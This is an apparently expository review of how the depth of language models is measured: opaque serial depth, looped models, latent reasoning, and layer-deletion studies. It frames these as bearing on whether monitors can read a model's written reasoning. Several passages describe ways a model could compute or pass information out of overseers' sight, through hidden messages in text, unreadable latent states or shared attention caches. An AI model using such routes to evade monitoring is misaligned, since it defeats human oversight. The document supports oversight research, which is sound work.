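Most of the limits also concern inputs that grow without bound, and they rule out only methods that are always right. "There might be special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine," the computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine. One theorem about transformers with several layers needs no unproven assumption, but Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, the theorem rules something out only when the prompt has around 10 to the power of 10<sup>34</sup> tokens, far more than in ordinary use.

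Kurtulush also tested that model on ordinary benchmarks. On GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 23.1% with direct answers to 91.1% with written reasoning. On school science questions, accuracy was 90.5% either way. Kurtulush interprets this as support for a serial bottleneck and classes GSM8K among the hardest problems in P. But GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, so theorems about growing inputs don't rule out a 28-layer network solving them in one pass. The result is good evidence that this model needs to write out its arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that every model of its depth would need to.

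There is a serious reply to all this, which is that lower bounds make some traces necessary. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can reach on randomly drawn inputs. Suppose someone replaces a finished trace with dots, or with a copy of the question. The model then has only a constant number of passes in which to use the input, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, no matter how developers trained it. This also answers the objection about worst cases, because the ceiling is an average. For A<sub>5</sub>, a set of 60 of the 120 permutations of five items, the ceiling for long lists is blind guessing, or 1 in 60. (This too has to assume that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, since otherwise a shallow circuit would solve the problem.)

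He and colleagues also prove that no shallow computation can produce, or even approximate, the traces of a model that exceeds the ceiling. The tokens in such a trace must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. If a model reliably composes very long lists of permutations, an observer can therefore conclude that sequential computation passed through its trace, even if the trace is unreadable or inaccurately describes what the model did.

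I think this reply succeeds for tasks with a known ceiling, but few tasks outside theory have one.

He and colleagues treat the ceiling as unknown for the competition mathematics problems they also tested models on. Their theorem also doesn't make the length of a trace a measure of internal computation. For the cups, a trace has to grow faster than log *n*, and *n* steps are enough. A transformer that can compose 64 permutations in one pass could in principle process a list of 1,000 by writing about 16 intermediate arrangements. Another might write all 1,000, and a third might check each one several times and write 5,000. If none of them can process the whole list in a single pass, all three need their traces, although the longest is about 300 times the length of the shortest.

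## The longest serial path, and models that repeat their layers

How much a model has to write depends partly on how much it can do in one pass. People usually judge that by counting layers, though it isn't obvious what one layer is. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, so 192 would be an equally reasonable count. Transformers also rescale their numbers at several points in each layer, a step called normalisation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether normalisation should count as a separate layer, and whether attention should count as deeper than a plain matrix multiplication. Two developers who answered these questions differently would report different depths for the same network.

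### Counting operations on the longest path

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah avoid this problem by counting elementary operations. They treat the network as a circuit of gates that either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transform a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the length of a path. An operation with more inputs has to be built as a tree of two-input gates, so summing *n* numbers adds log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up, to the length. Summing eight numbers, for example, takes three rounds of adding in pairs.

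Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four numbers each, and one output. Each hidden layer ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Summing | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

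The second hidden layer is twice as deep as the first because each of its numbers depends on four inputs rather than one, but counting layers would give both the same depth.

To get from this to *opaque* serial depth, someone marks the points in the circuit that a person can read. The algorithm then follows every path from each readable point to the next, adds up the operations along the way, and keeps the largest total. In an ordinary language model, the prompt and every written token are readable, so the longest opaque path is a single forward pass, no matter how long the trace becomes.

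The researchers calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths and wrote a program that does the calculation automatically.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program | Bound by hand, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 188 |

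The depth per layer hardly varies within this family, so the more careful count gives little information beyond the number of layers. The program's bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some shortcuts. For instance, it may count adding a constant to a sum as a separate operation, when the constant could be one more item in the sum. But the program takes seconds, while the calculation by hand can take hours.

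Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the program to argue that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense models, in which each token passes through all the parameters. They calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts test model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison is weak because the test model had only 28 layers and was evaluated on a text of 512 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* later reported the opposite order for two Gemma 4 models, with a bound of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the dense model with 31 billion.

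### How depth grows in different architectures

The measure is more useful for comparing types of network. In the table below, *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width, *S* the length of the text in tokens, and *R* the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Type of network | Longest opaque path grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *S* + log *d*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *S*) × log *d* |
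| Latent reasoning, if nobody can read the steps | *R* × *L* × (log *S* + log *d*) |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | no limit in these terms |

In a transformer, attention carries information to a later token only by moving it up a layer, so a path through *L* layers has at most *L* steps. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one token to the next within the same layer, so a path can get longer as the text does. With 26 layers and a text of 32,000 tokens, a path can have about 32,000 steps in a recurrent network, compared with 26 in a transformer.

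Some networks that run recurrently are shallower than they look. The Mamba design carries a running summary of the text from token to token, but it can also compute each new token directly from the previous ones in a mathematically equivalent way. The definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, regardless of the order in which a chip does the work, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

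These growth rates make an older, less formal argument precise. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and co-authors argued that language models have to reason in writing to solve hard enough tasks, because these tasks need a longer serial chain than one pass allows, and a transformer can extend the chain only through written tokens. People can read those tokens, so they should be able to see at least part of the reasoning.

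The argument works only if "hard" means serially long. A question about an obscure fact may be hard without needing a chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning in an uncertain environment as an example of a serially long task, because theorists believe that low-depth circuits cannot solve it in general. The tokens also have to mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, but they cite experiments in which models that needed written reasoning struggled to hide it from a monitor. Even if both conditions hold, the argument doesn't cover every harm, because, as Sheffield and colleagues concede, models can do some harmful things without much hidden serial reasoning.

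### A rule for what counts as readable

The definition does not specify which points are readable, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use the information at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering what training shaped that information to do. If training taught the model to imitate human writing at that point, with little pressure towards anything else, people can probably understand the information there.

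Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second idea into a rule, which they first published in September 2026. A point counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable output there during pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of existing material. Code and images count as well as prose.
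- Developers have not added outputs with new meanings, such as invented tokens or raw internal states.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the output as a code for some other kind of data.

They clarify that training must not adjust the model by passing error signals backward through the tokens, because this could turn the tokens into arbitrary carriers of information.

A company can apply this rule before it trains a model, while it is choosing the architecture. But the rule ignores what later training does to the text. If a model's reasoning gradually turned into gibberish, its depth would stay the same, because the tokens would still count as readable. The depth also stays the same if developers train the model to do several steps it used to write out in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept both consequences and want companies to test directly whether people can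 follow the reasoning.

They also changed the gates. In their version, a gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10<sup>26</sup> gates. One gate can therefore multiply two numbers by fixed parameters, add the results and apply a ReLU. With these rules and further shortcuts, they get a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand. Both are correct upper bounds for the same network, so a depth figure is informative only when compared with others calculated the same way. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

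For a standard transformer, their measure comes to roughly

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *d*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *S*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets again mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a maximum text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

| Model | Depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, width 4,096, 131,072 tokens | 4,920 |
| The same with twice the layers | 9,840 |
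| The same with twice the width | 5,160 |
| The same with twice the text | 4,980 |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters and most of the arithmetic per token, but adds only about 5% to the depth, so depth is a poor guide to total work. It would also be a mistake to read 4,920 as a number of reasoning steps, because 65 of the 82 operations per layer come from the logarithmic terms, which represent summing long lists of numbers.

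Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that this depth correlates strongly with the number of layers. None of the open models that reason in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many is about twice as deep. If the computation used to train the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years.

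Two models are much deeper than their layer counts suggest. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that updates a running summary of the text. Like Mamba, this attention has a parallel equivalent, but one that is somewhat deeper than Mamba's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the extra depth a moderate reason for concern, though probably a smaller one than the same depth from stacked layers would be.

They attribute the high figure for the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in their definition. Each of its 61 layers contains two small normalisation procedures that repeat the same steps many times. Each procedure adds 100 to the path, for a total of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. The procedures take in only 16 numbers and have no learned parameters, so they can't do substantial reasoning. A company could reasonably explain such procedures to an outside evaluator and leave them out of the count.

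The flaw explains only part of DeepSeek's excess. Sheffield and colleagues report that the longest remaining path is 25% shorter without these procedures. That still leaves a depth of at least 9,150, compared with the formula's figure of about 5,400 for a standard 61-layer model with a width of 8,192 and a text of a million tokens.

### One model, two depths

DiffusionGemma's depth bound is either 1.1 or 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model, depending on what counts as readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and processes it all at once. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It keeps the tokens with little uncertainty and replaces the others with random ones, then repeats this up to 48 times.

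Each step passes two things to the next: the canvas, which anyone can read, and a list of numbers for each position. The list mixes the representations of all possible tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so it can keep several candidates open at once, even if the visible text shows no sign of them.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the bound on the longest opaque path at 608,016 if the mixtures count as unreadable, since the path then runs through all 48 steps. If the mixtures count as readable, the bound drops to 23,571. The ordinary model's bound is 21,235. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so even if the mixtures count as unreadable, its usual depth is probably nine or ten times that of the ordinary model.

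The DeepMind researchers tested the assumption by overwriting the mixtures. They kept only the most likely tokens at each position and flattened the rest of the distribution. When they kept the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, the model did as well on coding, mathematics and science tests as it did unchanged. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up, reported good performance with only the single most likely token and attributed the earlier loss of performance under tight restrictions mostly to the sampling procedure.

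These experiments are good evidence that the model doesn't depend on much hidden information in the mixtures, because the results held up when the researchers removed it. They don't show whether people can understand the tokens that remain. On 800 prompts from real users, the likelier tokens were mostly early predictions of the final text, at the same position or close by. Many of the top eight tokens made no apparent sense. Late in the process, the model often gives nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven are then fairly arbitrary.

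Readable snapshots also leave out what happens between them. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can see that the model's best guess changed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that finding out why takes more work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count reasoning in such mixtures of tokens as readable, because it still consists of tokens and the training hasn't changed, but Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque, because the model never saw such mixtures during pre-training. If a model wrote 1,000 reasoning steps as mixtures, its longest opaque serial path would be about 1,000 times as long under the second definition as under the first. Sheffield and colleagues therefore classify DiffusionGemma as deep, although they count diffusion models that pass on only tokens, such as LLaDA and Dream, as no deeper than ordinary models.

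The experiments favour the lower figure for the current DiffusionGemma. There is still a case for the stricter rule, because the results may not hold for the model's successors. The DeepMind researchers warn that their results depend on details of its architecture and training, and that heavy training for correct answers alone could make the mixtures much harder to read.

### Looped models and continuous latent reasoning

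A looped model gains depth without gaining parameters. Geiping, McLeish and co-authors built one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Huginn has eight layers. The first two turn the text into an internal state, the middle four run repeatedly as a block, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. On every round, the block receives the encoded text along with its own previous output. With 32 rounds, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

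Opaque serial depth includes this extra computation, unlike parameter count and layer count. If the whole network runs *k* times before each token, its opaque serial depth is *k* times as great. A 120-layer model and a 60-layer model that runs twice therefore have about the same depth.

Continuous latent reasoning also removes the written token between reasoning steps. Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and co-authors at Meta introduced in 2024, feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input. A looped model still produces a readable token after its last round, whereas Coconut can take many reasoning steps before it writes anything. In the 60-layer example, 1,000 such steps would raise the depth from 4,920 to 4.92 million if nobody could read the states in between. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether those states are unreadable, because states that stayed close to ordinary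 token representations might still be readable.

Extra loops improve accuracy, but each one usually adds less than the one before. Saunshi and co-authors (2025) trained models that ran four layers up to 12 times, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of layers a token passed through. On that pattern, going from 6 loops to 12 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2. The benefit also depends on the task. Huginn stopped improving after fewer loops on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, than on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

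More loops can also make a model worse. Fu and co-authors (2026) found that standard looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six rounds and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could train with up to twelve. Huginn, by contrast, could run for 64 rounds after training with an average of 32. Later models use far fewer. Ouro uses four rounds, and Loopie, a larger model with 20 billion parameters, uses two. A model can therefore have a high loop count because its design tolerates many rounds, even if the later ones contribute little.

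There is little evidence that each round corresponds to one unwritten reasoning step. There is also no theoretical reason to expect this, because one layer can combine many pairs of instructions at once, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for permutations. In that case, a single round would accomplish as much as many written steps.

The predictions of trained models don't show an obvious sequence of steps either. Ouro is trained so that it can stop after any round, which lets an observer convert its state into a token after each round and compare the results. In informal tests with the 2.6-billion-parameter version, the predicted token was the same after every round in more than 95% of cases, and many of the changes affected only the wording. This suggests that the first round determines most tokens, and that the rounds don't usually correspond to successive intermediate answers.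 The later rounds may still have prepared information that attention used for later tokens.

The token in such readings is a by-product. The next round uses the full internal state, which may contain much more, so the readings don't make the states between rounds a readable bottleneck. To show that the token captures what matters, researchers would have to restrict the state to what the token conveys and check that the model still works, as the DeepMind researchers did with DiffusionGemma's mixtures.

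### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer similar to Huginn. According to the report, OpenAI was limiting loops to keep the written reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues treat the looped design as suggested by press reports, not as established fact.

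Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to this report by saying that the depth of Astra's "computation graph" is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His statement neither confirms nor rules out loops. It is also a company's description of its own product, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published the necessary details.

Those who found the statement reassuring argued that a 32-layer model that loops through its layers twice has the same opaque serial depth as a 64-layer model that runs once, and is no harder to oversee. They said it may even be slightly easier to oversee, because both rounds share the same parameters, which limits what they can compute. They are right about depth. If Astra has only two or three times as many layer passes as its predecessors, its depth is far below that of a model that reasons for thousands of steps without writing anything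 down.

How easily developers can add loops is more concerning than the loops themselves. An ordinary model's depth is fixed once training starts, and a deeper model is slower and more expensive to train. Developers of a looped model can do most of the training with few loops and add more later, if the model still works with more, as Huginn did. Sheffield and colleagues think the greatest depth used in practice matters most for models whose depth can vary, but that it is also useful to know how deep such a model could easily go.

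The comparison with GPT-4 may also understate the change. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced. At the historical rate of growth, even a doubling would take three or four years.

The most serious objection concerns the memory that attention uses. A transformer caches certain internal states of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A looped model produces a separate set of states in every round, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Geiping and co-authors describe a way to save memory by reusing slots. If a model runs for ten rounds but has room for only five sets, the states from round six overwrite those from round one, the states from round seven overwrite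 those from round two, and so on.

When the model starts round one of the next token, attention reads the previous token's round-one slot, which holds states from round six. Information has now passed from a late round back to an early one without going through a written token. It can advance five rounds, pass to the next token, advance another five, and so on. After 1,000 tokens, the hidden chain could be about 5,000 rounds long, although no token went through more than ten. Geiping and co-authors note that sharing states this way makes the computation deeper than the number of rounds.

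If a model works like this, Korbak and co-authors' argument no longer applies in its original form, because written tokens are not the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. The model would still have to produce tokens to keep the chain going, but their content could be irrelevant.

There is no public evidence that Astra shares cached states between rounds. Whether Pachocki's statement rules this out depends on what he meant by the computation graph. Under both published definitions, depth is the longest opaque path through the whole output, so a chain through the cache would count in full. A model with such a chain could not stay within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth over a long text. But if he was describing the computation for a single token, his statement is compatible with a much longer chain.

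Sheffield and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, say that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and they regard greater depth as a possible contributing cause. Pachocki has said that the ability to monitor written reasoning is declining, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. A model could become harder to monitor because it can do more without writing or because training has made its writing less informative, and the public evidence doesn't distinguish between these causes.

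Redwood Research wants companies to publish depth figures that outsiders have verified (*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, 2026). The figures would cover internal prototypes and released models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The verifiers wouldn't need to see the architecture. It could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the verifiers. Redwood Research also wants companies to disclose whether their models share cached states with one another, because this could allow hidden communication while adding little to the depth.

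A verifier could tell whether a cache had lengthened Astra's longest serial path by applying the published definition to the whole output. The resulting figure would still be only an upper limit on the depth of the computation that produced any particular answer.

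## How many layers do useful work

A token in an 80-layer network goes through all 80 layers whatever the question, but the answer may depend heavily on only some of them. A network's *effective depth* is the number of layers that contribute substantially new computation. Researchers can't determine it from the architecture, so they estimate it by experiment, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same model.

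### Routes around a layer

A transformer layer adds an update to the running state, an arrangement called a residual connection, so the state still reaches the next layer if an experimenter deletes that update. In older designs without residual connections, each layer replaces the state with its own output, so all information about the input has to survive every layer.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, pointed out that a residual network with *n* blocks has 2<sup>*n*</sup> routes from input to output, because a signal can go through each block or around it. Three blocks give eight routes, only one of which goes through all three. In a 110-layer image network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the routes go through 19 to 35 blocks.

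They then deleted parts of trained networks. The accuracy of VGG, an image network without residual connections, fell to chance whichever layer they removed. The residual network's error hardly changed when they removed a single block, and was still around 20% after they removed ten. They compared this behavior to that of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. They also measured the gradient, the error signal that adjusts the parameters during training, and found that most of it came through routes 10 to 34 layers long.

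The gradient figure describes how the network learned, not what its answers depend on, so it does not show that the network was effectively 10 to 34 layers deep. Counting routes is also imprecise, because each block computes on the sum of everything that reaches it, not on each route separately. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) offers another explanation of the deletion results, in which successive blocks refine a shared estimate, so deleting one leaves the estimate slightly rougher. The computation would still be sequential, but it would tolerate a missing step.

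### Deleting layers from language models

In 2024, several groups found that language models tolerate layer deletions too. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the consecutive layers that changed the direction of the running state least, then briefly retrained the model to repair the join. Llama-2-70B could lose up to about half its layers before its accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

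The same experiments are good evidence that those layers are not idle. Even after retraining, the models' next-token predictions got steadily worse as more layers were removed. Any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. A multiple-choice test can miss a lot of damage because the model only has to rank the right option first.

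Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on answers from the intact model. It kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests where it had to write out a solution. Even full retraining on GSM8K's own training problems restored only part of the loss:

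| Model | GSM8K before pruning | After pruning | Best score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Removing a single layer sometimes sharply reduced performance. The researchers gave Llama 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of its answer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed any one of several layers near the middle, so the drop wasn't just due to errors building up over longer solutions. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to balance parentheses in code. Removing other layers made little difference, and summarising news articles was mostly unaffected. The number of layers that can be removed without much harm therefore depends on the task.

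### What the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* whether deeper models build longer computations or spread the same computations over more layers. They ran most of their tests with ten GSM8K problems on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

**Size of the updates.** They found that the length of each layer's update, relative to the length of the running state, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. Part of this drop is expected because the state grows as updates accumulate. Each layer rescales its input, so an update's effect depends on how far it turns the state. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns it by about 18 degrees if the state has length 3, but by only about 6 degrees if it has length 10.

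The direction of the updates also changed near the middle. Many updates in the first half pointed partly against the existing state, which suggests those layers were erasing information. Updates in the second half mostly strengthened what was already there.

The researchers skipped a layer by passing its input on unchanged, then measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. The late layers therefore contribute to the output, even though they mostly don't build on one another's results.

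In another version, the researchers skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. A late layer has fewer layers above it to pass its results to later tokens, but that can't explain a drop at the midpoint, where about 40 layers remain. The second half seems mainly to adjust the probabilities for the next token, which fits with the predictions one can read from the middle layers.

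If a model solved a multi-step problem one step at a time in a single pass, later steps should happen in later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's state at a given layer with an average state and checked whether the answer changed. In arithmetic problems, replacing any token's state affected the answer until about the middle of the network and hardly affected it after that. Numbers used in later operations did not stay important into later layers than numbers used in earlier ones.

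They also computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and layer 10 mattered three times as much, the score would be (3 × 10 + 1 × 30) / 4 = 15. The score did not rise with the difficulty level of competition problems from the MATH dataset, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer questions from the MQuAKE dataset. With 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small increase.

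Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the large model had used its extra layers for new computation at the end, its last layers should have been hard to predict from the small model. The researchers conclude that the large model spreads the same computation over more layers. I find this the least conclusive of their tests because it covers only one pair of models, and a linear map can reproduce most of a state while missing a small component that decides the answer.

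The overall pattern held for most of the other Llama and Qwen models they examined, but Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and it began combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar depth inefficiency in models of protein sequences.

### A stable ratio in the Qwen-2.5 models

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used some of these tests to estimate the effective depth of Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One measure places the effective depth at the layer where updates switch from opposing the running state to reinforcing it. Another uses the first layer whose five most likely tokens overlap with the final layer's five by more than 30%. DeepSeek made the long-reasoning versions in the table by training the same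 Qwen models to imitate its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag, by updates | GSM8K, by updates | AIME 2024, by updates | GSM8K, by token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Its long-reasoning version | 28 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Math-7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Its long-reasoning version | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
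| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Its long-reasoning version | 48 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Its long-reasoning version | 64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

*Effective depth as a share of all layers, from the results of Hu and colleagues.*

Effective depth by the first measure is mostly between 55% and 75% of the layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers, but that the proportion of layers that are effective stays roughly constant. They also find that long-reasoning versions don't use more of their depth, and that models don't use more of it on harder tasks. The long-reasoning models presumably do better because they write more tokens, each with about the same effective depth.

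The comparison with long-reasoning versions is the most convincing of the three, because each pair has the same architecture. The comparison of sizes covers only three different depths, since the two smallest models both have 28 layers. In the comparison of difficulty, the 14B and 32B models show a slightly higher share on the mathematics problems than on HellaSwag. The difference is three layers in each case, which could be noise or a small real effect.

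The measures give inconsistent results, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they are somewhat unstable. For the 32B model on GSM8K, the effective depth is 73% of the layers by one measure and 94% by the other. By a third measure, based on how far each layer's prediction is from the final one, the effective depth of the smallest long-reasoning model is 75% on HellaSwag, 89% on AIME and 7% on GSM8K.

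### Why a removable layer can still be useful

Deletion can make a layer look less important than it is, because other layers may do much the same work. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that this is usually the case. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers rotated the states of 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts. Neighbouring updates were nearly unrelated in direction, which makes a smooth step-by-step process unlikely. The researchers also fitted a formula to about 200 training runs and found that the part of the prediction error due to limited depth is roughly proportional to 1 / depth.

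Suppose 40 layers each supply an independent, noisy estimate of the same quantity, and the model averages them. Removing one layer raises the expected squared error by less than 3%, so each layer looks dispensable, but removing 20 doubles the error. All 40 layers do useful work, although the computation has only one step.

The researchers can't rule out other explanations for the 1 / depth pattern, and they allow that some of the computation may be sequential. When Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", an early group of layers retrieves information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracts "Seattle". The layers within each group could be averaging. Dozens of layers would then carry out a few successive steps, so neither the layer count nor the number of deletable layers would give the number of steps.

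Deleting a layer can also make it look more important than it is. The next layer receives an input unlike any it received in training, and some of the damage comes from that mismatch. Retraining removes much of the mismatch, but it can also train the remaining layers to do the deleted layer's work. Deletion therefore doesn't isolate what the layer originally did, with or without retraining.

Measures based on how similar the states are have a more basic problem. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define effective depth as

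*L* / (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − *k*/*L*) × *r*(*k*))

where *L* is the number of layers, *r*(*k*) is the average similarity between states *k* layers apart, and the sum runs over all distances from 1 to *L* − 1. The result is *L* if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. But suppose every layer adds an equally large update that has nothing in common with the others. The states after layers 30 and 31 still share 30 updates, so they are very similar. The formula then gives 2*L*/(*L* + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers, even though no layer repeats another's work.

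Real models score about as low. The effective depth of OLMo-2-7B is 3.7% of its 32 layers, or about 1.2 layers. With random parameters instead of trained ones, it is 3.6%. A measure that is nearly the same for trained and untrained networks can't show how many layers do useful work. Gahtan and colleagues also say this, and recommend the measure only for describing how the running state changes. Their result doesn't undermine the skipping experiments on Llama, which measured effects on later computation and on the output.

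A model with a lower share of effective layers can also perform better. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) counts a layer as effective if its nonlinear part makes enough difference to performance. By this count, all 12 layers of a 12-layer model were effective, compared with 18 of 32 in a deeper one. The deeper model had six more effective layers and performed better. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that depth predicted performance across 132 open models, even after they accounted for width.

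Small changes late in the network can also decide an answer. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny update is enough to swap their order. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which late layers changed Phi-4-Reasoning's answers for the worse. The model had to work out how two people in a story were related. On the hardest stories, the prediction read from its intermediate layers was correct up to 50% of the time, but its final answer was correct only 10% of the time. The final top token was often a blank line to fill in, possibly because the prompt lacked the format the model was trained on.

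### Harder problems in a controlled test

Curth and colleagues at Microsoft Research partly dispute the finding that models use no extra layers for harder problems. They suspect that earlier tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. If three tokens in a 100-token answer need ten more layers than usual, the average rises by only 0.3 layers.

Their stories consist of short statements such as "Gregory is Stella's son", and the model has to complete a final sentence with one word, such as "grandson". The stories get harder as the number of relations the model has to combine increases from two to ten. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to easier stories began to appear several layers earlier than correct answers to harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did poorly at every level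 of difficulty.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed one relation in a story, then copied in one token's state at one layer from the original version. If this restored the original answer, the information about that relation was still at that token and layer. In longer stories, the information generally moved to other tokens in earlier layers, so the models used more of their layers to combine information across the text. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from these ordinary models limited, which seems right. For instance, the information also reached the final token earlier in longer stories about siblings, but not in longer stories with more varied relations.

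The effect was clearer after further training on the task. When the researchers trained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models, correct answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models. When they trained only a small set of parameters added to the attention components, correct answers appeared at about the same depth regardless of difficulty. The models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories, however.

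The models that adapted their depth most lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, which the lightly adjusted models handled well. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on stories of familiar length has no layers left for longer ones.

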